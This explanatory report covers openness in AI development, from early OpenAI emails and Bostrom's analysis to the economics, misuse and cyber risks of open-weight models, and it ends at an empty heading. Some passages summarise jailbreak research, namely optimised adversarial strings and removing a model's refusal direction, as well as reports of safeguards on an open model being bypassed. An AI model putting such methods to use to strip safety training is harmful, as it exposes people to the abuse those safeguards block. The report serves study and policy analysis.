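# Short-term and long-term effects of openness in AI development

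## What does openness in AI mean, and who first proposed ending it later?

Openness in AI development means sharing with outsiders what a developer makes or learns while building AI systems. Academic researchers routinely publish their methods. When large technology companies began hiring them in the 2010s, they mostly kept publishing, partly because a young researcher's reputation depends on it. Many people now think this practice does good for a time and then becomes dangerous, so a developer should share freely while its systems are weak and start withholding as they grow powerful, a change called "the switch" in this report.

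### What a developer can share

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes openness about scientific ideas, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and an organisation's goals. An organisation can be more or less open about each. He suggests that a lab at the far extreme would run webcams and microphones in its offices so that outsiders could follow research conversations and management meetings, or would hire out its staff to help other groups working on similar problems. Even the most open large developers are far less open than that. Bostrom's list has no separate entry for weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model work, though much of the current debate is about them.

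A developer can be open on any one of these and closed on another. When Bostrom wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences but released the source code only some of the time. In 2015 Google released the source code for TensorFlow, its software for building machine-learning systems, but kept its records of users' searches and clicks private. In 2021 OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems for training and testing language models, but not the weights of GPT-3, its main language model at the time. In 2023 the French company Mistral let anyone download the weights of its model Mistral 7B but did not publish the text it had trained the model on.

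The remaining forms of openness affect what outsiders know about a project more than what they can build from it. Openness about capabilities means telling people what a system can do. In its 2023 report on the first Gemini models, Google gave their scores on many tests but not the size of the larger models. Labs can also be open about safety techniques. In 2022 Anthropic published constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against a written set of principles, but it keeps the weights of its Claude models private. A lab can also be open about its goals while planning to publish less of its research, as OpenAI was in its 2018 charter.

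The forms of openness can't be fully separated. Bostrom favoured openness about safety techniques as long as it did not lead to too much openness of the other kinds, since explaining how to control a system may also reveal how it works. Ideas also spread without being published, because staff and interns change employers, and a company has much less control over what they remember than over whether to upload its next model.

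### What weights allow

A model's weights are numerical values, often billions of them, that are adjusted during training until the model's outputs fit the training material. The program that runs a model can be short and fairly generic, so most of what the developer paid for is in the weights, and anyone who has them has a working copy of the model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the training data and code are public. A closed model can be used only through its developer's service. The user sends a request to the developer's computers and receives an answer. The developer can record the request, refuse it, suspend the user's account, change the model overnight or retire it.

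Someone who holds the weights can run the model on their own machines without an account, and the developer never sees the requests. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on material they choose. A hospital might do this to adapt a model to clinical notes, and someone else might do it to remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Holding the weights also lets people examine the values the model computes internally as it runs, which much research on how models function requires. They can keep the same version for as long as they like and pass copies to others. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning, but it happens on the developer's machines, where the developer can inspect the training material and reject it.

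Free weights do not put the largest models within everyone's reach, because those models need expensive hardware. People who download the weights also cannot tell from them how the developer made the model, so they could not repeat the training from scratch. People often call open-weight models "open source", which makes this easy to miss.

### The proposal to close later

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory co-chaired by the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the investor Sam Altman. Altman expected its work to lead to AI that surpassed human intelligence, and he told the journalist Steven Levy, "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." Levy asked whether this would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that if many people had AIs, they would restrain the occasional bad actor, but nothing would counteract a single AI vastly more powerful than the rest.

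In private, the founders had allowed for more exceptions to openness. Three weeks before the launch, Altman emailed Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". OpenAI (2024) published the email nine years later. The requirement applied to individual releases, and Altman did not suggest that the lab's general policy would change at some stage of progress.

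Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander attacked the public promise in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which quotes the Levy interview at length. Musk and Altman had been asking who would use advanced AI, but Alexander doubted that anyone would be able to, because of what Bostrom calls the control problem, the difficulty of making advanced AI do what its designers intend. He imagined a Dr. Good, who tests his system until he is confident it is safe, and a Dr. Amoral, who skips the testing and is therefore faster. Dr. Good can win only if he has a lead, for instance because the best researchers have joined him. If he publishes his plans, he loses that lead, because Dr. Amoral can download and run them while Dr. Good is still testing. Open development therefore lets the most careless person able to build the system set the pace for everyone.

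Alexander said this conclusion assumes that AI is difficult to control and that there will be a "hard takeoff", meaning a jump from feeble to superhuman AI in about a month. He granted that if progress is slow and the systems are easy to manage, the important question is who controls them, and OpenAI's plan makes the most sense in that case. He did not think the danger of monopoly was serious enough to outweigh the danger of losing control. He pointed out that Microsoft's dominance in software had not lasted, and that governments break up or regulate companies that grow too strong. Dr. Evil would be a real worry if AI could make its owner stronger than the US military before anyone had time to react, and still obey its owner, but Alexander considered that a reason to withhold the research from him.

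His evidence for a hard takeoff was mostly an analogy with evolution, which took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears and only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. That analogy is weak evidence for a forecast about software. AI has since spent years in the middle range that he thought might be very brief, where it is useful to many people but not yet beyond human control. This slower progress weakens his case against sharing early work, but it doesn't affect the point about Dr. Amoral, which requires only a close race and a safety step that takes time.

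Alexander did not propose a switch in this essay, though people sometimes trace the idea to it. He concluded that AI should no more be open source than nuclear weapons should, and ended by hoping that OpenAI's leaders "have a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly". His reasoning also counts against switching late. He suspected that once researchers had the few basic principles needed to build an AI about as clever as a cow, they would need only more computing power to go further. If he was right, the early papers are the dangerous ones, and a lab that closes late will already have published them.

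The essay reached OpenAI's founders through a competitor. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, emailed Musk to congratulate him on landing a Falcon 9 rocket. He also warned that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety and might increase the risk to the world, linked to Alexander's essay, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Hassabis had a stake in the matter, since Altman had conceived of OpenAI as a way for someone other than Google to develop advanced AI first. Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that reprints documents from public records, published the full thread in *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), including the names that earlier copies had blacked out.

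Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and leading scientist, answered the same day. He fairly summarised the essay's argument that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. He did not dispute this. He wrote that as the lab got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was definitely "the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" within minutes.

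This email is the earliest clear statement of the plan to open first and close later among the documents that have come out about OpenAI's founding. Sutskever's reason for closing later was safety, which is a public benefit, but the only reason he gave for opening first was that it would help the lab recruit. Bostrom also noted that openness helps with hiring, but he set that benefit aside because he was asking what is good for the world. The email is therefore evidence of what OpenAI's founders intended, but it provides very little evidence about whether early openness benefits anyone outside the lab. Sutskever also didn't say how anyone would know that the lab was close to building AI.

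The email became public because Musk later sued. OpenAI (2024) quoted it in a blog post as proof that he had understood the plan, though the quotation in the main text stops just before the remark about recruitment. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had missed the filing deadline, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The lawsuit therefore did not settle what the founders had promised one another.

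In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted an answer for a fact-checker at *Wired* magazine that partly disclosed the plan. He proposed to say that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that in the longer term it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved the wording.

Outsiders also took up the question that year. Bostrom released his paper as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2016 and published it in the journal *Global Policy* in 2017. It was, as far as he knew, the first scholarly work directly on the subject. He judged that most openness does good in the near term but may do harm near the arrival of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. He therefore suggested that a project might start open and "switch to a closed development policy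 at the appropriate time", but he recognized that others can't rely much on a policy the project can reverse. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed, and found that people in the AI safety community disagreed about this as much as people outside it.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed itself to providing "public goods" that would help society on the way to artificial general intelligence, which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. At the time, these public goods included publishing most of its research. But OpenAI expected that "safety and security concerns" would lead it to publish less of its research later on, and that it would become more important to share work on safety, policy and standards.

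In its charter, OpenAI forecasts that it will share less and that what it shares will change. This is only a forecast, since the charter doesn't set a level of capability at which OpenAI would publish less or assign anyone to decide when that point has come. OpenAI also calls safety research more important to share, without quite promising to share more of it.

### The view in a form that evidence can test

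Alexander, Sutskever and Bostrom held slightly different positions, and the widely circulated version is looser than any of theirs. According to that version, sharing AI research, code and weights does more good than harm while systems are weak but more harm than good once they approach dangerous capability, and a developer can recognise the change and stop sharing early enough to prevent much of that harm.

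The claim that openness is beneficial early on would be wrong if sharing weak systems mostly helped careless developers catch up. Openness would also not be harmful later if access to powerful systems helped defenders more than attackers, or if attackers could get the same abilities elsewhere. Even if both claims are true, ending openness later could still fail because the important knowledge is already public, because nobody can tell when the time has come, or because the developer chooses the date to suit its commercial interests.

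## Does openness help while AI systems are weak?

Bostrom split this into two questions: whether openness makes AI develop and spread faster, and whether that is desirable in the near term. If openness speeds AI up but faster AI does more harm than good, sharing is a mistake even while systems are weak. His answers are about sharing ideas and source code, but most of the evidence since then is about sharing model weights.

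### How sharing can speed research up or slow it down

In the short term, sharing existing work almost certainly helps it spread. Economists call software and ideas non-rival goods because one person's use doesn't leave less for anyone else. Another copy costs almost nothing to make, so more people will use the work if it is free. Bostrom expected this effect to be positive but small, because so much AI research was already public.

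Over a longer period, openness also affects what firms choose to research. The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that monopolies raise prices, but their profits fund new inventions. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a firm can't easily charge for an idea once others know it. Suppose a training method would cost a lab $10 million to develop and would be worth $50 million to the whole industry. If competitors can copy it at once and the lab's own share of the gain is only $5 million, the lab won't develop it, and the industry will miss out on a net gain of $40 million.

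Firms nevertheless publish a lot of research, and Bostrom collected several reasons. One is "absorptive capacity", which means that a company doing original research has staff who can understand and use other people's discoveries. Copying also takes time, so the inventor has a head start even after explaining everything. The inventor may also own a complementary asset, which is something that gains value from the idea. For example, a mining company that publishes a new way to reach difficult ore still profits from its own ore, and a software firm can give away a program and charge for support. Researchers want recognition, which pushes labs away from secrecy, though not necessarily from patents. Openness also reduces duplicated work and spares inventors from negotiating over many overlapping patents.

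Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, examined how such motives work for AI models. They used data from Hugging Face, the main site for downloading models, to fit a mathematical model in which owners choose how open to make their AI models and application developers then choose which one to build on. They estimated that the short-term benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate cost, so owners must have been expecting most of the return later. If so, the supply of open models could shrink when those expectations change.

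### One lab's choice and a rule for every lab

Bostrom was more confident about a single lab choosing to be more open than about a rule that makes all labs more open. A law or a strong professional norm lowers every developer's expected earnings from its next idea, so total research spending may fall. He could not say whether the savings from less duplicated work would make up for that drop. Even if such a rule slowed research slightly, people might be better off, since more of them could use existing tools at lower prices. If it slowed research a lot, the losses would probably be much larger than those gains.

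The question matters in practice because the EU's AI Act exempts "open-source" models from some of its requirements. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer et al., 2025) treats the definition of "open-source" as a choice regulators must make with developers' incentives in mind.

Bostrom thought that if one lab gave up some profit to share more, this would plausibly speed progress, because its competitors could still keep their own secrets and earn money from them. He assumed the lab would otherwise have spent the lost profit on something that doesn't affect technology, such as its owners' consumption. If the money would have paid for more research, the case is weaker.

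Giving away inventions can also reduce innovation. Saint-Paul (2002), in *Growth Effects of non Proprietary Innovation*, modelled an economy in which philanthropists give away designs while firms invent others for profit. The free products compete with the paid ones, which makes inventing for profit less attractive. If each free design discourages more than one paid design, total innovation falls, and people can end up worse off than if the philanthropists had done nothing. This happens only under some assumptions, and the model doesn't show how common they are. Saint-Paul (2003), in *Information sharing and cumulative innovation in business networks*, found that sharing can benefit even a selfish firm when inventions build on one another, because the firm can use others' improvements.

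Bostrom limited his conclusion because of the crowding-out model. He was most in favour of open work on theory and better methods, and less sure about open products that compete directly with commercial ones. By that standard, releasing weights is doubtful, because a free model can replace what competitors sell, while a new training method helps them improve it.

So far there is little sign that free models have crowded out the large closed developers. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, Taboga (2026) looked at OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes software developers' requests to many different models. OpenRouter measures use in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The share of tokens going to the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released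 its open-weight model R1, to 23% in July 2026. But weekly use of these closed models rose nearly fortyfold over the same period, from 0.34 to 13.2 trillion tokens. Taboga attributes this to the companies' complementary assets, including coding tools, customer contracts and the computers needed to serve many users.

Companies without such assets may be more exposed. In the three days around the release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, shares in Zhipu AI fell 35% and shares in MiniMax 17%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have other large businesses, lost about 1%. Zhipu and MiniMax also release open-weight models, so a free model may hurt other suppliers of free models most. Taboga warns that other news moved markets on the same days, including renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. It is also unclear from the closed labs' growth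 how much more they would have invested without competition from free models.

Open models may also depend on the closed labs' spending. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs so that it gains some of the original's ability. The accusation remains contested, but if it is right, closed labs paid for part of what the open labs gave away, and the benefits of free models would shrink if closed labs stopped investing.

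### Whether faster AI is good in the near term

On his second question, Bostrom judged that faster AI would be good on balance, mainly because it would bring economic gains across many industries. He wrote that self-driving vehicles might save many of the 1.2 million people who die on the roads each year. He also cited a McKinsey forecast of several trillion dollars a year in economic impact by 2025, though he noted that it included technologies other than AI.

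He listed military uses, cyberattacks, surveillance of dissidents and lost jobs as concerns. A developer could make an exception to openness for something plainly harmful, such as code for autonomous weapons, but basic research is too general for anyone to speed up only its good uses. He thought benefits were at least as plausible as harms in each area, since surveillance might also suppress crime and automated weapons might kill fewer civilians. On jobs, he expected AI to resemble earlier automation, which caused hardship at first and large gains later.

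These arguments are weaker than the one about growth. Surveillance might reduce crime, but it also harms dissidents when the police use facial recognition to find them. Bostrom also recognised that the gains from openness might be uneven. Free software costs a poor user nothing, but people with technical skills and suitable hardware often benefit most from it.

### How much money open-weight models save

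*Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that few studies have measured the economic effect of open-weight models. The most detailed estimate comes from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), which compared models' daily prices and use on OpenRouter from May to September 2025 with the models' scores on standard tests.

Open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for closed ones. Competition explains much of this difference. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the open models that people used scored about 90% as high as the closed ones. Yet closed models still accounted for about 80% of tokens and about 96% of revenue.

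Nagle and Yue then calculated what buyers could have saved. For each closed model in each week of that summer, they looked for an open model that was both cheaper and better on a given test. Where they found one, they assumed that all the closed model's use moved to it. This would have cut total spending by about 70%. They put the whole market for such services at $35.1 billion in 2025, so the same percentage cut would have saved $24.8 billion.

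That figure measures savings that buyers missed. To estimate the actual saving, Nagle and Yue asked what users of open models would have paid for the cheapest closed model of at least equal quality. They put the saving at $350 million to $1.23 billion a year, or 1% to 3.5% of the market. The true benefit may be larger, since the calculation leaves out models that people run on their own machines, the value of fine-tuning, and any pressure that free models put on closed models' prices. The estimate is also uncertain because OpenRouter handled only about 1% of the market, and its users may be unusually willing to try new models.

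The $24.8 billion may also overstate what buyers were missing. They may have been paying for reliability and legal guarantees, or to avoid the trouble of changing suppliers, and test scores don't measure any of these. Much of the saving would also have been a transfer from developers to customers. This is Schumpeter's tradeoff again, because buyers gain at once but the closed labs have less money for research.

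Buyers have since moved a good deal of work to open models. At Vercel, a company that routes requests for software developers, the open-weight share of tokens rose from under 10% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026 (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*). Large businesses have been slower, and executives said in August that they were still mostly experimenting (Kulp, 2026, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*). But among business customers of the data company Databricks, the open-weight share rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*).

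The actual savings are therefore probably larger now than in 2025, but the new figures don't measure the increase. Open models accounted for only 14% of estimated spending at Vercel in August. If customers had paid the average closed-model price for the same tokens, the total bill would have nearly doubled. That overstates the saving, because many would have chosen a cheap closed model or used less AI.

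Some uses barely appear in such figures. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal, which a closed model could not do. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but its survey of developers found that open models reached production, meaning regular use in a finished product, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The developers' most common complaint was the cost of computing equipment.

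### Research that needed the weights

Outside researchers have used downloadable weights to find flaws that they could not easily have found through a chat window. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues looked for strings of text that would make a model answer requests it normally refuses. With the weights of Vicuna, an open model, they could calculate how each change to a string affected the chance of a compliant answer and improve the string step by step. Strings that worked on Vicuna often worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 too, though they rarely worked on Anthropic's Claude 2. Developers of closed models thus learned of a weakness in their own products from research on an open model.

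In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues compared the internal activations of thirteen open chat models on harmful and harmless requests. They found that a single pattern in each model largely controlled refusal. When they removed it, the models answered harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. This showed that the safety training was shallow. The method also lets anyone with the weights undo that training with little compute, and people soon posted models altered this way for others to download.

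Nobody has convincingly estimated the value of this research, and not all of it depended on public releases. Anthropic, for example, studies the internal workings of its own closed models. Public weights let outsiders do such work without the developer's permission and check one another's results on the same model.

### Harms from open models

The best-documented everyday harms involve images. In August 2022 Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Users could switch off its safety filter and train it further on pictures of their choice. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, found 20,254 AI-generated images posted in one month on one dark-web forum. Its analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke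 British law. The charity warned that offenders could legally download the software and make the images offline, where nobody could detect them.

Adults are victims too. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants for producing images of identifiable people, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times. Of these variants, 96% depicted women, and many were meant for making sexual images without the person's consent. Someone could build one in fifteen minutes from about twenty photographs on a good home computer. A download isn't the same as an abusive image, so these figures are a better measure of how available the tools are than of how many people were harmed.

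Open text models have also helped criminals, but releasing them may have added less harm. In 2023 a seller on a criminal forum offered WormGPT, a tool for writing fraudulent emails, and said he had built it on the open model GPT-J. By 2025 the security company Cato Networks had found later versions running on the open model Mixtral and on xAI's closed model Grok. If criminals can readily use either kind, withholding one open model prevents little fraud.

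Closed image models can also cause serious harm. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X got xAI's Grok to edit ordinary photographs so that the people in them appeared undressed. xAI could restrict the feature after an outcry, but Stability AI could not restrict copies of Stable Diffusion on users' own computers.

Whether the benefits outweigh these harms depends partly on what one counts as a benefit. The $24.8 billion figure is for savings that people could have made, while the figure of $1 billion or less is for savings they did make and leaves out the research and the farmers' phones. Similarly, counting every abusive image made with an open model overstates the effect of its release if offenders would otherwise have used another tool. The release of Stable Diffusion probably did make a large difference, since the leading closed image generators of 2022 blocked sexual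 content. A total in dollars would also hide the fact that most people harmed by these images gain nothing from cheaper tokens.

The savings and the worst harms also come from different products. Nagle and Yue studied text models and left out image generators, so the savings they estimated can't offset the abuse of Stable Diffusion. For research, code and the text models of the past few years, the everyday benefits look larger than the everyday harms, leaving aside biological and cyber attacks. For image generators, the harms may already have outweighed the benefits in 2022, when AI was weak by current standards. A developer therefore can't assume that a release is harmless just because the system is far from superintelligence. Bostrom doubted that anyone could steer basic research away from harmful uses, but a company releasing a finished model can consider which harmful uses that model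 will make easy.

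## Why might the same openness do harm as AI becomes powerful?

Bostrom's long-term case against openness is about AI at or above the human level, and has almost nothing to do with fraud or abusive images. He expected such AI to bring two problems. The first is the control problem, which also worried Alexander. The second is the political problem of getting the people who hold such systems to use them for the common good. Openness can make one of these problems easier and the other harder.

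Bostrom thought openness could affect both problems by speeding up AI, making the race between developers closer, or involving more outsiders. He gave speed little weight because he expected a bit more openness to change the pace only modestly. Faster progress would leave less time to prepare, and safety research might fall behind, since safety researchers already share much of their work and would gain less from more openness. But an earlier superintelligence might also prevent other catastrophes, such as nuclear war or an engineered disease. Outsiders can help most when a lab is open about its safety work and plans, which is different from publishing its methods. Most of his argument against sharing methods and code is therefore about the race.

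### How sharing shortens a lead

A developer can be ahead of others because it has better methods, more computing power or more useful data. If everyone publishes their methods and code, only the differences in computing power and data remain, so more developers will be close to the front. Suppose a lab is twelve months ahead of its nearest competitor, and nine of those months come from training methods that only it knows. If it publishes the methods and the competitor quickly adopts them, the lead shrinks to about three months.

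A lead matters because some safety work may have to wait until the system exists. Bostrom imagined a control method that takes six months to design, install and test after the rest of the AI works. With a twelve-month lead, a lab whose system works in January can finish the safety work in July, six months before its competitor's system works. With a three-month lead, the competitor's system works in April. If the competitor skips the safety work, it can use and improve its system for three months before the careful lab is ready. The careful lab can still pause, but it would lose the lead to a less careful competitor, and perhaps also lose its influence over what happens next.

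If the competitor also spends six months on safety, the leader finishes in July and the competitor in October, and the short lead does no harm. The danger comes from a close competitor like Alexander's Dr. Amoral, and Bostrom expected any large enough group of competitors to include one. If each competitor independently has a 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two competitors and 65% with ten. Real labs don't decide independently, since they watch one another and a law could bind them all. But a larger group also finds it harder to agree to wait.

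A close race also makes it harder for a lab to use a safety measure that weakens its system. Bostrom gave the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A lab far ahead could accept the slower speed while it looked for a better method or persuaded others not to launch the faster version. A lab only slightly ahead would lose its lead as soon as it switched the safety measure on. Such a handicap may be worse than a six-month delay, because it lasts until someone finds a way to remove it.

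The argument assumes that labs will need time at the end to develop control methods. They will need less if methods developed on weaker models also work on stronger ones. The argument also assumes that a lead is very valuable. In a gradual transition, a careless lab that gets ahead by three months might win customers without gaining any lasting control over the future. Openness could also make developers less eager to race. Bostrom noted that developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety, though they would have to believe that the winner will share.

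He treats early and late openness differently because ideas spread anyway. If advanced AI is still far off, competitors will probably know today's methods by the final stage whether or not a lab publishes them now. Publishing early therefore gives people the benefits sooner without shortening the leader's eventual lead much. But a method published in the last year could help competitors catch up by months that the leader needs for safety work. This reasoning fails if a lab could have kept an early discovery secret until the end, or if nobody can tell which year is the last.

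### When attack is cheaper than defence

Powerful AI could also do great harm without a race, even if every system did exactly what its user wanted. Bostrom asked what would happen if engineering a microorganism that could devastate the natural environment became cheap, while protection against it remained far too expensive. If many independent groups could make the organism, someone would probably release it eventually, by accident, in a war, in a blackmail attempt or out of a wish to destroy. He thought cyberattacks, drones or some unforeseen technology might give attackers a similar advantage.

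Bostrom used this example to argue against a world with many independent powers, but it applies directly to model weights. Releasing weights gives everyone with suitable hardware an ability whose use one company could previously monitor. This does little harm while the model can't help much with an attack. As models improve, the number of people who have them matters more, unless defences improve as quickly.

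Cybersecurity offers some early evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete attacks on software without human help. The company gave access only to selected defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also had strong abilities of this kind. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. Restricting Mythos therefore gave defenders a head start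 of about five months.

Defenders can lose such a head start if repairs reach users slowly. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied the web browser Firefox, whose developers publish security fixes before users receive the updated program. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Publishing source code has long helped people find and repair flaws, but it becomes riskier when a cheap, widely available model can work out from a repair how to attack everyone who hasn't installed it.

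It is less clear how much harm has followed. Nathan Lambert, who writes in support of open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had been released in April. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely kept this view but admitted he was nervous about it. He pointed out that finding a flaw in a browser is only one step in an attack. A rise in disclosures can also mean that defenders are finding flaws first.

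According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is a program that lets a model carry out tasks. Open-source agents can often run on closed models, so the report doesn't show that open weights made the attack possible.

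### How far behind open-weight models are

By most recent estimates, open-weight models are about three to seven months behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to score as high on a general index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

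Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. After a release, the gap grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out. The gap at release has not narrowed steadily. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in early 2025.

The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months on its general index in the first part of 2026. The gap was longer for cyber abilities. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch's Lee and Barry (2026) compared GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on their cyber index, with earlier closed models and found that it was six to seven months behind.

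In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put the gap between open-weight and frontier models at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In later tests on simulated computer networks, reported in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an open-weight model whose weights came out in November matched a closed model from June, though neither completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held while openly available models had become more capable. The risk can therefore grow even when the gap is steady, because attackers can download increasingly capable models.

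How far open models lag behind the frontier also depends on the test. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public tests may make some open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

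These figures differ somewhat from the lead in Bostrom's argument because they compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This would make the leader's true lead longer. But the leader's nearest competitor may be another closed lab only weeks behind. If the gap were the lead, three months would be too short for six months of safety work, and six or seven months would barely be enough.

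The figures also don't show that openness caused the race to be close. An open-weight model's score measures its developer's progress but doesn't identify the cause. Moonshot may have learned from published research, hired experienced staff, bought enough computing power or, as Anthropic alleges, trained on Claude's outputs. To measure the effect of openness, one would need to know how far behind Moonshot would be if other developers had published less. Releasing weights may also help a competitor's research less than publishing methods would, because nobody can work out the training process from the weights.

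The cause of the gap matters less for misuse. The gap is roughly the time defenders have between when an ability is first sold through a monitored service and when anyone can download it. AISI treats this time as advance notice.

### The argument for spreading powerful AI widely

A twelve-month lead that gives a lab time to make its system safe may also give it time to use that system to gain power over everyone else. In a 2015 interview with Levy, which Bostrom quotes, Musk's answer to this danger was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group would have an overwhelming advantage.

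Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, developed the same idea in his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that even with perfect technology, no single superintelligence could be benevolent towards everyone, because people disagree too deeply about what is good. He would rather rely on a balance of power, in which people and institutions with competing interests check one another, as they do in democracies and markets.

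Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had one, he expects trials would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford better representation than the other. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity. One person with superintelligent hacking ability could break into almost any system, but if everyone had that ability, people would use it to find and repair the weaknesses first.

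On this view, withholding models becomes more dangerous as AI improves. Zuckerberg writes that "the most dangerous scenario" would be leading labs training powerful models and keeping them to themselves, however much they justified it as responsible. Such a lab could end up with a single superintelligence that no other system could check. Bostrom's careful leader needs time alone with the world's most powerful AI, and everyone else would have to trust that leader during that time.

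His view of defence has some support. Meta's essay cites a recent security incident in which Hugging Face relied on open models to repair its systems. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agrees that shared access matters for protection when AI can break into voting or benefits systems (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). But Lane adds that if everyone used AI designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open.

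The lawyer example works because a court has a judge and rules, and each side's lawyer can answer the other's. An engineered disease can't be countered this way, because giving everyone a superintelligent biologist wouldn't get everyone a vaccine before the disease reached them. Cybersecurity is somewhere in between. Defenders can fix software before an attack, but only if they find the flaw early and users install the fix. The Firefox experiment suggests that if everyone gets a strong model on the same day, attackers may be quicker than defenders to use it.

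Zuckerberg's proposals partly answer this objection. He wants labs to give governments partly trained versions of new models so that engineers can secure important systems before release. He also expects defenders to have more computing power than criminals and, in some cases, better models. Anthropic tried to give defenders a similar head start with Mythos, but Zuckerberg hopes to do so without delaying public releases. On biology, he would control physical materials, speed up the approval of treatments, and change strategy if examples of harm emerged. Waiting for examples is reasonable for many small harms, but it is a poor approach when the first example could be a pandemic.

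His argument also supports wide access more clearly than it supports open weights. Much of Meta's essay describes personal AI agents that Meta would offer to billions of people, and Meta promises only "some open source models" alongside them. A closed service can spread the benefits of AI widely, but the owner stays in control. People who worry about the power of AI companies therefore have a better reason to want open weights than people who only want everyone to have the benefits of AI, such as a good lawyer.

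### Whether many AIs would keep one another in check

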